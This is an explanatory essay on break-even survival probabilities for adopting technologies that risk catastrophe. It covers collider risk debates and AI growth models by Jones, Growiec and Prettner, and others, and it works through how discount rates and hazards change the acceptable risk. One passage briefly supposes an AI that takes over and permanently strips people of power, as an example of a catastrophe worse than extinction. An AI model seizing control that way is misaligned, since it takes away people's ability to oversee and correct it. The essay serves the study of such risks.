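# Break-even survival probabilities for risky technological development under different discount rates

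## The choice and the quantities in it

Some technologies offer a society a large, lasting gain but also risk a disaster from which it would never recover. One hypothetical technology would permanently raise everyone's welfare by a quarter but might end civilisation soon after its introduction. A society that refuses it keeps its present welfare, say 100 units a year, while a society that adopts it gets either 125 units a year or nothing. The break-even survival probability (p*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at which adopting and refusing the technology have equal expected value. Adopting is the better bet only if the actual chance of survival is higher than p*. The acceptable risk, 1 − p*, is the largest probability of catastrophe at which adopting is still no worse than refusing.

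Refusing a technology that might end civilisation also carries risks. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* about artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. Without it, he writes, 170,000 people go on dying every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity stays exposed to other threats to its survival, which he expects to grow. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can either have a dangerous operation now or live with a smaller daily risk that adds up. A rule against all risk cannot settle such a choice, because both options carry some. A society following a rule of always taking the smaller risk would have to give up any amount of health and comfort to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending civilisation, and hardly anyone would accept that. The daily deaths count in favour of a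 technology only so far as it would prevent them.

Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the opposite mistake, which he calls the argument of dominant risk. The argument is that because an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth with a probability of about 1 in 100 million a year, an experiment with a smaller chance of destroying the world is nothing to worry about. Kent asks why one danger should justify adding another that people could easily avoid. He seems right, and the break-even comparison does not treat background danger as a reason to accept more. Asteroids shorten a society's expected future whether or not it adopts the technology, so they favour adopting only if the technology would help to deflect them.

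### Expected value and welfare

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Kent's example comes from a dispute over a particle collider, in which one group of physicists put the chance of destroying the Earth below 2 in 100 million. Multiplying that bound by the 6 billion people then alive gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most would accept no more than ten or so deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that people are normally averse to risk, so a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of 120. Similarly, p* is the threshold for someone who cares only about the average, and someone who dislikes risking the whole future will usually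 want a higher chance of survival.

The 100 and the 125 are units of welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Welfare differs from income because extra money does less and less for people who already have plenty. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) gives the example of eating sushi for breakfast when you already have it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. The utility curvature (γ) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

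A technology that raises welfare by a quarter is a much larger improvement than one that raises incomes by a quarter. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year and the value of a year of life at about $250,000, a figure inferred from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. A year of life is then worth about six times what a person consumes in it, so a 25 per cent rise in consumption adds at most about 25/6, or 4 per cent, to yearly welfare.

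The gain ratio (G) is yearly welfare with the technology divided by yearly welfare without it, which is 1.25 in the opening case. It requires a fixed zero for welfare, because adding 100 to both 100 and 125 would leave the difference unchanged but lower the ratio to 1.125. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) sets the welfare of the dead at zero, so that any life worth living has a positive number, and most of the later models do the same. This zero is a convention, but how far present life stands above it is a substantive question, and the answer strongly affects G.

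### Discounting and the hazard rate

Both options produce welfare over many years, so comparing them requires adding the years up. Discounting reduces the weight of each successive year by a fixed percentage. At 2 per cent a year, 100 units of welfare next year count as about 98 today, and 100 units in fifty years count as about 37. The present value of a stream is the sum of its discounted yearly amounts. For a constant stream that never ends, Jones divides the yearly amount by the rate, so 100 units a year have a present value of 5,000 at 2 per cent, or fifty years' worth, and 10,000 at 1 per cent.

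Pure time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. The discount rates that governments and firms apply to money usually also reflect the expectation that later people will be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. If incomes grow at 2 per cent a year, they double in about 35 years, and under logarithmic utility (a common assumption, γ = 1) an extra dollar then adds half as much welfare as it does now. Someone with no pure time preference would still discount the dollar for that reason, but not the welfare. A calculation that has already converted income into welfare accounts for the higher incomes, so discounting for them again would count them twice.

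In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist Andrew Leigh argued that discount rates of 3 to 5 per cent make sense for streams of income but fit badly with the survival of future generations. At 5 per cent, he said, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. The value of ρ is itself disputed.

The hazard rate (h) is the yearly probability of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, given survival so far. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a century is about 37 per cent. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accounts for the hazard by multiplying each future year's welfare by the probability that civilisation survives to that year.

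A constant hazard then behaves exactly like a discount rate. A hazard of 1 per cent multiplies expected welfare by 0.99 for every year that passes, and so does a pure time preference of 1 per cent. After t years the two together give

e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t),

and the present value of 100 units a year is 100/(0.01 + 0.01) = 5,000, the same as with a time preference of 2 per cent and no danger whatever. (Growth in the number of people pulls the other way, and a steady rate of it comes off the discount rate.)

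Pure time preference and the hazard enter the arithmetic in the same way, but they mean different things. Pure time preference is an attitude that a person may think mistaken and drop, whereas the hazard is a fact about the world that a new weapon or a better vaccine can change. A constant discount rate also can't represent every hazard that changes over time. A hazard fixed at 1 per cent makes a catastrophe certain eventually, but in Aschenbrenner's model a hazard that falls fast enough leaves a positive chance that civilisation never destroys itself.

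Bostrom likewise warns against raising the discount rate to account for the chance that we won't live to enjoy later benefits, because his model already includes the chance of dying. His hazard is an individual's yearly risk of death, while Aschenbrenner's is the risk to civilisation as a whole. The same mathematics applies to both, but the individual risk is far larger because everyone now alive will eventually die even without a catastrophe.

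### Extinction, collapse and recoverable disaster

Leigh's lecture distinguishes extinction from other disasters with a survival term in the welfare sum, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 forever after it goes extinct. In a depression, a war or a pandemic, consumption drops and later recovers while the survival term stays at 1. For example, if a disaster halves welfare for twenty years and a full recovery follows, then at a discount rate of 2 per cent the society loses about 820 of its 5,000 units, roughly a sixth. In an extinction, it loses all 5,000. At a lower discount rate the gap widens, because more of the value lies in the years after the recovery.

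Collapse without recovery, in which people survive but never rebuild, lies between these. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) count it as an existential risk, along with extinction and any other outcome that locks humanity permanently into a drastically worse state. Aschenbrenner assigns all such outcomes zero welfare from then on. This is exact for extinction, and he thinks it is a fair approximation for something like a war that permanently sends humanity back to the Stone Age. He leaves out a slow slide into permanent world dictatorship, in which people's lives might still have some value.

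Setting welfare after an unrecoverable collapse at zero treats the collapse as if it were as bad as extinction. This biases the calculation toward refusing the gamble, unless life after the collapse would be worse than no life. If the survivors instead kept 20 units of welfare a year, the bad outcome in the opening gamble would have some value, and a society could accept a somewhat higher probability of it than of extinction.

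### From colliders to artificial intelligence

People stated acceptable risks of this kind before they had a method for deriving them. Kent recounts how physicists at Los Alamos in the 1940s considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation to support this figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up on the spot.

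The question returned with a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began operating in 2000. Some feared it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it had consumed the Earth. Most experts thought this practically impossible on theoretical grounds. Two groups of physicists also derived upper bounds on the risk from the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars, and at first presented these bounds as reassuring in themselves. Kent circulated the first version of *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that September. He took British limits on radiation hazards, which allow about one chance in a million a year of killing a handful of people, and scaled them up to the whole population. This gave a limit far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if the lives of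 future generations count too. Critics objected that he had considered the possible harm but ignored the experiment's benefits. Kent partly agreed, but insisted that a benefit could at most justify the risk, not make it negligible.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, included the benefits in his cost-benefit analysis of the collider in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which Parson (2007) criticizes in detail in a long review, *The Big One*. Posner valued the research at $250 million a year, which gave a net gain of $400 million over ten years. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that to allow for future lives, and multiplying by $50,000 each. With a risk of 1 in 10 million a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the expected loss was $500 million, so the collider failed the test by $100 million. As an illustration,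 dividing Posner's net gain by the discounted loss of humanity gives a break-even risk of about 1 in 13 million a year.

Parson shows how little it takes to overturn the verdict. With CERN's bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected loss drops to $10 million and the collider passes easily. With benefits of $200 million a year, it is not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. Posner had also cut the value of a life a hundredfold for very improbable deaths, for reasons Parson finds unpersuasive. A conventional value would multiply the loss by 40 to 100 and shrink the break-even risk accordingly. Gary Feldman, a Harvard scientist, told The Harvard Crimson that "risk-benefit analysis is only useful if the risk is non-zero". This is too strong an objection to the threshold itself, which exists whatever the actual risk is, but it is a fair reminder that a threshold does not show how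 dangerous a technology is.

Posner also used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, dividing yearly spending on protection by the loss from a catastrophe to find the probability at which that spending would make sense. For asteroids, dividing $4 million a year by $600 trillion gives a probability on the order of 1 in 100 million. The break-even comparison has the same form, with the gain from a technology in place of the cost of protection.

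Jones brought the problem into growth theory. His 2010 draft opens with a passage from Posner and then discusses the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. Jones published the article in 2016 as *Life and Growth*. In the 2013 version, a person decides whether to do research. Research most likely raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability π it kills the researcher. Stopping leaves consumption unchanged. The person compares (1 − π) times the welfare of the richer life with the welfare of the present one. This is the gamble that opened this section, applied to a single life. Aschenbrenner then replaced the individual's risk of death with a risk to civilisation as a whole.

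The models of artificial intelligence begin with Jones's November 2023 paper, in which he asks when a society should keep using a technology that speeds up growth but may kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner then asked how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk. Bostrom notes that earlier work mostly gave weight to all possible future generations. He counts only the people alive now, and asks when to launch the technology as well as whether to.

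## The break-even formula and the effect of the discount rate

The break-even comparison involves three values, each a sum of welfare over all the years to come. V0 is the value of refusing the technology, V1 is the value of adopting it and coming through safely, and Vc is the value of whatever follows a catastrophe. V0 is itself an average, because a society that refuses still faces its background dangers. If the chance of coming through is p, adopting has an expected value of

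pV1 + (1 − p)Vc.

After extinction there is no welfare, so Vc is zero and the second term vanishes. Adopting and refusing are then equally good when V0 = pV1, so

p* = V0 / V1.

With V0 = 1 and V1 = 1.25, p* is 0.80 and the acceptable risk is 20 per cent. Jones uses the same equation, in different notation, to model artificial intelligence, as do Growiec and Prettner.

### Catastrophes better or worse than extinction

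Some catastrophes leave survivors. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give the example of an AI that takes over and permanently strips people of power without killing them. Keeping Vc in the equation and solving for p gives

p* = (V0 − Vc) / (V1 − Vc).

At break-even, the odds of survival equal the loss from a catastrophe, V0 − Vc, divided by the gain from success, V1 − V0. In the extinction case, the society risks losing 1 to gain 0.25, so it needs odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability p* of 0.80. If the catastrophe leaves a future worth 0.5, the society risks losing 0.5, so it needs odds of 2 to 1 and p* falls to 0.67. If it leaves a future worth −0.5, the society risks losing 1.5, so it needs odds of 6 to 1 and p* rises to 0.86. The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is therefore 33 per cent when the future left is worth 0.5 and 14 per cent when it is worth −0.5.

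If a collapse leaves survivors with 20 of their 100 units a year and doesn't change their effective discount rate, Vc is 0.2 and p* is 0.76, so the acceptable risk is 24 per cent. Treating that collapse as extinction gives 20 per cent, which is a fairly small error.

Outcomes worse than extinction can matter more, because the formula has no lower limit on their value. When a catastrophe could take several forms, Vc is their average value, weighted by the probability of each form given that a catastrophe happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, with a value of 0, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a long future of misery, with a value of −5. Vc is then −0.5, and the acceptable risk is 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if every catastrophe caused extinction.

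The formula also covers disasters from which a society recovers, and for these the discount rate has a large effect. If failure halves welfare for twenty years before the society recovers, as in the earlier example, p* is about 0.40 at an effective discount rate of 2 per cent and about 0.04 at 0.1 per cent. A patient society should therefore accept a high chance of a temporary disaster in return for a permanent gain.

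Health economists use the same equation to measure how bad an illness is. They ask patients what chance of survival would make them indifferent between living with the illness and taking a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. If a patient answers 0.80, life with the illness counts as 0.80 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

### Adding up the years

To see where the discount rate enters, take extinction as the catastrophe and let yearly welfare per person be constant, at 1 without the technology and G with it. The starting population is the same in both cases. The expected, discounted total then shrinks at the effective discount rate, r = ρ + h − n, where n is the yearly rate at which the population grows. Dividing each yearly amount by its effective rate gives, for each person in the starting population,

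V0 = 1 / (ρ + h0 − n0) and V1 = G / (ρ + h1 − n1).

Dividing the first by the second gives the break-even formula for constant yearly welfare:

p* = (1/G) × (ρ + h1 − n1) / (ρ + h0 − n0).

The subscript 0 marks the hazard and population growth without the technology, and the subscript 1 marks them with it. The one-time danger of introducing the technology is a transition risk, and p* sets the limit on it. The hazards h0 and h1 are state risks, which a society faces every year it spends at a given level of technology.

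Growiec and Prettner show why population growth is subtracted from the discount rate. In their model, everyone faces a yearly chance of dying individually and a yearly chance of dying with the whole species. A selfish person discounts later years by the sum of the two, since either one ends that person's life. Someone who cares about a whole line of descendants subtracts the birth rate from that sum, because new people replace those who die. If births exactly match individual deaths, the two cancel out and only the extinction hazard is left, which having children cannot reduce. Growiec and Prettner leave out pure time preference for simplicity, and adding it to their rate gives r.

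The formula holds only if the technology's one-time danger resolves at once, the rates stay constant afterwards, and both sums are finite. A sum is finite when its effective discount rate is positive. In yearly steps and without pure time preference, Growiec and Prettner's condition amounts to (1 − h)(1 + n) < 1. A hazard h of 0.1 per cent with population growth n of 0.5 per cent does not meet this condition, because 0.999 × 1.005 is about 1.004. Expected total welfare then grows every year, and the sum has no limit. A pure time preference of 1 per cent would make the sum finite.

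Infinite values make the break-even survival probability extreme or undefined. If only the value of success is infinite, any nonzero chance of survival is enough, and if only the value of refusing is infinite, no gamble is acceptable. If both are infinite, the ratio has no meaning. Income growth can make welfare infinite, as it does in some of Growiec and Prettner's calculations with γ = 0.7, where extra consumption loses its value unusually slowly. At a discount rate of 1 per cent and AI-driven growth of 5 per cent or more, welfare with the technology is infinite, and their planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. At 0.2 per cent, welfare is infinite with or without the technology, and they list the result as "not defined". These results depend on growth continuing at the same rate for ever, so they are poor guides to real decisions.

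### Which way the discount rate pushes

One might expect that anyone who cares more about the distant future should be more cautious about risking it. The formula shows that this is true of some technologies and false of others. Writing r0 and r1 for the two effective discount rates, it becomes

p* = (1/G) × r1/r0 = (1/G) × [1 + (r1 − r0)/r0].

Pure time preference appears in both rates, so it cancels from the difference r1 − r0, which equals (h1 − n1) − (h0 − n0). It remains only in the r0 underneath. Lowering ρ makes r0 smaller and so magnifies whatever difference the technology makes to h − n. That proves a rule with three cases:

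- If the technology leaves h − n unchanged, the difference is zero, p* is 1/G, and the discount rate has no effect.
- If it lowers h − n, the difference is negative, and a lower discount rate reduces p*, making more risk acceptable.
- If it raises h − n, the difference is positive, and a lower discount rate increases p*, making less risk acceptable.

The discount rate cancels in the unchanged case because a lower rate raises the value of the future that a society risks and the value of the improved future it hopes to win by the same proportion. This happens in Jones's simplest model, where a society decides how long to run a powerful AI, all the growth and danger happen at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. The discount rate and the number of people multiply both the expected loss and the expected gain, so neither affects the decision.

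When the technology leaves h − n unchanged, a higher background hazard has no effect on p* either. This is compatible with the main claim of *The Paradox of Doom*, in which Growiec and Prettner argue that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. Suppose ρ is 1 per cent and a society enjoys 100 units a year. With a background hazard of 0.2 per cent, its future is worth about 8,300 units, and removing a one-off 1 per cent chance of extinction is worth 83. With a background hazard of 1 per cent, its future is worth 5,000 units, and removing the same chance is worth only 50. Prevention becomes less worthwhile because its cost is paid today and stays the same. In the gamble, the loss and the gain both lie in the future and shrink in the same proportion, so p* for a technology with G = 1.25 stays at 0.80.

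The rule's result also depends on how safe refusing the technology is assumed to be. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If h0 is zero, no technology can lower it, so a lower discount rate can never favour adopting a technology unless that technology speeds up population growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption because a society that stops developing keeps the dangers it already has.

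### The size of the effect

The following table applies this kind of arithmetic to invented hazards and is not an estimate for any real technology. It uses a gain ratio of 1.25, a constant population, and extinction as the catastrophe.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | p* if the hazard falls from 0.2% to 0.1% a year | p* if the hazard does not change | p* if the hazard rises from 0.1% to 0.2% a year |
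|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.775 | 0.80 | 0.826 |
| 1% | 0.733 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| 0.3% | 0.640 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.533 | 0.80 | none |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 (if the hazard is above zero) | none |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the acceptable risk is between 17 and 23 per cent for all three kinds of technology, so the later hazard makes little difference. At a zero discount rate, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on the later hazard. If the hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation's expected future doubles from 500 years to 1,000. The value of refusing is 100/0.002 = 50,000 units and the value of success is 125/0.001 = 125,000, so the society should accept up to a 60 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Most of this acceptable risk comes from the longer future, since it would still be 50 per cent with no improvement in yearly welfare.

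If the hazard rises instead, refusing is worth 100,000 units at zero discounting and success only 62,500, so the formula gives a p* of 1.6. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, even an introduction that carried no danger would be a mistake, because a quarter more welfare each year does not make up for losing half the expected years. The same is true at every discount rate below 0.3 per cent. At exactly 0.3 per cent, only a perfectly safe introduction breaks even. In general, a technology that raises the hazard is worth considering only if G is larger than r1/r0. For this rise, that means a gain of more than 3.2 per cent at ρ = 3 per cent and more than 100 per cent at ρ = 0.

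When the discount rate is high, future safety can justify only a little extra risk. Suppose the technology permanently eliminated the 0.2 per cent hazard. At ρ = 3 per cent, p* would be 0.75, so the acceptable risk would rise only from 20 to 25 per cent. At 1 per cent it would rise to 33 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent to 73 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, justifying a one-in-three chance of extinction would take a much larger gain in yearly welfare, however safe the technology made the future.

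At ρ = 0 and with a constant population, p* equals h1/(G × h0), so it depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. If both were a hundred times smaller, at 0.002 and 0.001 per cent a year, p* would still be 0.40. At ρ = 1 per cent it would be 0.799, almost the same as if the technology left the hazard unchanged. Someone with no pure time preference therefore has to know whether a technology halves or doubles a danger that may be too small to measure. If it halves the danger, the gamble is worth taking at up to a 60 per cent risk, but if it doubles the danger, the gamble may not be worth taking at all.

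Jones's published model shows the same effect. In one calculation, AI immediately raises welfare close to its ceiling and cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. With births unchanged, population growth rises by half a percentage point, which lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. With γ = 3, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 27 per cent. He then uses a lower discount rate, so that AI cuts the effective rate from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent, and the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. With G set to 1, the formula comes close to both results using only the effective rates, since 1 − 1.5/2 is 25 per cent and 1 − 0.05/0.55 is 91 per cent.

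The direction of the effect is secure, but the 91 per cent figure depends heavily on the exact discount rate. Jones chose the lower discount rate to bring the effective rate with AI almost to zero while keeping the sum finite, and the value of success grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. Raising both effective rates by a fifth of a percentage point, to 0.75 and 0.25 per cent, lowers the figure to 67 per cent.

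### What the formula leaves out

Yearly welfare is constant in the formula, but in most economic models it grows even if a society refuses the technology. In those models, the discount rate matters even when h − n does not change. When Jones holds the death rate fixed, for example, the same reduction in discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent. Without AI, consumption still grows at 2 per cent a year and welfare slowly approaches its ceiling, so a more patient society has less to gain from reaching that ceiling at once. The direction of the effect can also depend on how much extra income raises welfare. With AI-driven growth of 30 per cent a year, Growiec and Prettner find that cutting the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 per cent under logarithmic utility, but lowers it from about 13 to 2 in a million when γ = 2.

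The formula also assumes that the gain and the danger arrive at the same time. A technology might take decades to deliver its benefits, or its catastrophe might come long after them, and discounting would then reduce the weight of whichever came later. Another assumption is that the only alternative to adopting the technology now is never adopting it. A society that could wait while researchers made the technology safer would have a third option, which might be better than both. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best policy while the risk can still be lowered.

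Finally, the formula treats the chance of survival, the size of the gain and the later hazards as separate numbers, although they may depend on the same unknown facts. Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten extinction in the same cases where it is powerful enough to raise living standards enormously. If so, the largest gains come with the lowest chances of survival, and multiplying an average gain by an average chance of survival overstates the value of adopting.

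## Gains in income and gains in length of life

The break-even formula uses yearly welfare, but economists usually forecast a technology's effects on incomes and death rates. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) converts AI's effects on both into welfare. Jones finds that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much a rich society values further income, and that it rises a great deal if the technology also lengthens lives.

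### How income becomes welfare

Jones measures consumption per person, c, so that the American average of about $40,000 a year equals 1. He then writes a person's yearly welfare as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū sets the level of welfare from being alive relative to death, which counts as zero. Without ū, welfare would be negative at every income whenever γ is above 1, so nobody would prefer living to dying.

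To find ū, Jones uses his estimate that a year of life is worth about six times yearly consumption, which he gets by spreading a value of around $10 million for a 40-year-old's life over 40 more years. In the model this ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)),

where u′(c) is the welfare that a little extra consumption adds per unit. Setting v at 6 for today's average American gives a ū of 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Present welfare is 6 units a year in all three cases.

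When γ is above 1, welfare cannot exceed ū, because the second term is negative and approaches zero as people get richer. At γ = 2, for example, welfare is 7 − 1/c. An average American already has 6 of the 7 possible units, so even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth. At γ = 3, the increase would be a twelfth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, but each doubling of consumption adds only about 0.7 units.

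The following table gives illustrative figures calculated from these three functions. It shows the risk of extinction that would be acceptable in return for an immediate and permanent rise in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay constant.

| Consumption rises to | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55 times | 40.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
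| infinity | any risk short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The choice of γ changes the answer by less than a factor of two for a doubling of income, but it matters far more for very large gains. At γ = 3, a doubling already provides three-quarters of all the welfare that extra income could bring.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones's first model is the simple one in which all the growth and danger arrive at once and consumption stays constant afterwards. A society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g but carries a yearly extinction hazard h. With N people, expected welfare is

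e^(−hT) × (N/ρ) × u(e^(gT)).

One more year of use brings a probability h of losing everyone's future, which costs h × (N/ρ) × v(c) when measured in years of consumption. It also raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g for ever, a gain of g × (N/ρ). The factor N/ρ cancels, taking the discount rate and the population with it, so the society should keep going until

v(c) = g/h.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so the expected loss from each further year of risk rises until it equals the gain.

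Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year and an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, a figure he describes as "completely made up". The society should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life, v(c), is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so the society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

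This one-in-three risk of extinction is the best stopping point. It is lower than the break-even risk, which is 40 per cent for a 55-fold rise in consumption, as in the table above. At the stopping point, a society with logarithmic utility has an expected welfare of 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 units a year, 12 per cent more than the 6 units it would have if it never started.

At γ = 2 a year of life gains value much faster, because v(c) is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent. At γ = 3 the society stops after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27 per cent and a total risk of 2 per cent.

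If the hazard is 2 per cent a year, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Under logarithmic utility, Jones's rule shortens the best period of use steeply but continuously, from 40 years to 20 at a hazard of 1.25 per cent, about 7 at 1.5 per cent and zero at 1.67 per cent. Someone relying on the rule would have to know a yearly extinction risk to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody knows any such risk that well. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

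The rule also implies that rich and poor people would choose differently. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone with half the American average, and 13 years' consumption to someone with twice the average. With growth of 10 per cent, the poorer person would want to start using the AI at any hazard below 4 per cent a year, and the richer person only below 0.8 per cent. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might therefore be more willing to take the risk. He added that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

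The model probably overstates the appeal of long use, because it assumes that incomes stop growing once the AI is off. A forum post that extends Jones's work, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, instead lets incomes grow at 2 per cent a year without AI and spreads the danger over the years of use. In a nearly logarithmic case, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, that would cut the total risk from about 31 to 14 per cent. In another case, the best choice becomes not to use the AI at all.

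### Infinite income and longer lives

Jones's second model includes growth without AI from the start. Society either never adopts AI or adopts it permanently, and adoption carries a one-time risk of immediate extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year. With AI, it either grows at 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme case of what economists call a singularity.

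AI may also cut ordinary deaths, from 1 per cent of the population a year to 0.5 per cent. That would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate without AI is 2 per cent. Jones calculates these acceptable risks:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
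| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the row for γ = 2, a society permanently at the ceiling of 7 units has a present value of 7/0.02 = 350 per person in the starting population. A society without AI starts 1 unit below the ceiling, and 2 per cent growth shrinks that gap by 2 per cent a year. Discounted at a further 2 per cent a year, the total shortfall is 1/0.04 = 25. Refusing AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325, and infinite consumption is worth 350, so p* is 325/350 = 0.929 and the acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent.

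With 10 per cent growth the gap closes faster, and the shortfall is 1/0.12, or about 8. Most of the possible gain from income comes from growing at 10 per cent, and making consumption infinite adds little. The 7.1 per cent is half the 14.3 per cent that a society with no growth of its own would accept, because a society that is getting richer anyway gains less from getting rich at once.

At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite welfare, so any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and counts it in favour of higher values of γ. It is reasonable to reject a utility function because it leads to such an extreme conclusion, but this does not help in choosing between higher values such as 1.5 and 3.

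Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. Extra consumption adds less and less to a year that is already good, up to a ceiling, whereas lower mortality adds whole years at full value. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which raises the value of success with infinite consumption from 350 to 7/0.015 = 467. The acceptable risk then rises from 7.1 to 30.4 per cent. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units", since both change the number of people alive.

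The same trade-off appears in the first model if the AI also makes the population grow while it runs. The forum post on Jones's model shows that the population growth rate n is subtracted from the yearly hazard h, so the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(h − n). If the population grows at least as fast as the hazard, the society never has a reason to stop. Few people would accept that conclusion, which depends on counting additional people as full compensation for the risk to everyone.

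Jones's second model relies on the same kind of counting, because lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. To check whether his result depends on this permanent growth, he considers a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population, so a total view without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent in exchange. This check works for someone with no time preference, but it compares only the final populations. Reaching the larger population takes generations, and that delay would reduce the gain for anyone who discounts.

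*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post that reworks the second model, objects that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 per cent under the total view, which counts every additional person fully, but 8 per cent under a formula in which each additional person counts for less than the last. Jones's figure of 25 to 30 per cent therefore depends as much on the total view as on the medical gains.

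### Why less discounting can raise or lower the acceptable risk

At γ = 2, as at γ = 3, less discounting can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. When Jones cuts the effective discount rate without AI from 2 to 0.55 per cent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves mortality.

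The sign rule explains the rise, because lower mortality lowers h − n. The value of success increases from 467 to 7/0.0005 = 14,000, but the value of refusing only from 325 to about 1,234, so p* is 0.09.

When mortality stays the same, so does h − n, and the fall from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent comes entirely from ordinary economic growth. At the lower rate, the future at stake is worth 7/0.0055, or about 1,273, and infinite consumption improves on ordinary growth by 1/0.0255, or about 39. As the effective rate approaches zero, this improvement can never exceed 1/0.02 = 50, but the value of the future grows without limit, so the acceptable risk approaches zero.

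### Growiec and Prettner's much smaller numbers

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner can refuse AI and have safe growth of 1.75 per cent a year, or accept a chance of immediate extinction in return for growth of between 5 and 40 per cent. (They also model a risk that mounts over time.) With AI-driven growth of 30 per cent, they find these acceptable risks of immediate extinction:

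| Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 13 in a million |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 12 in a million |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 7 in a million |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 2 in a million |

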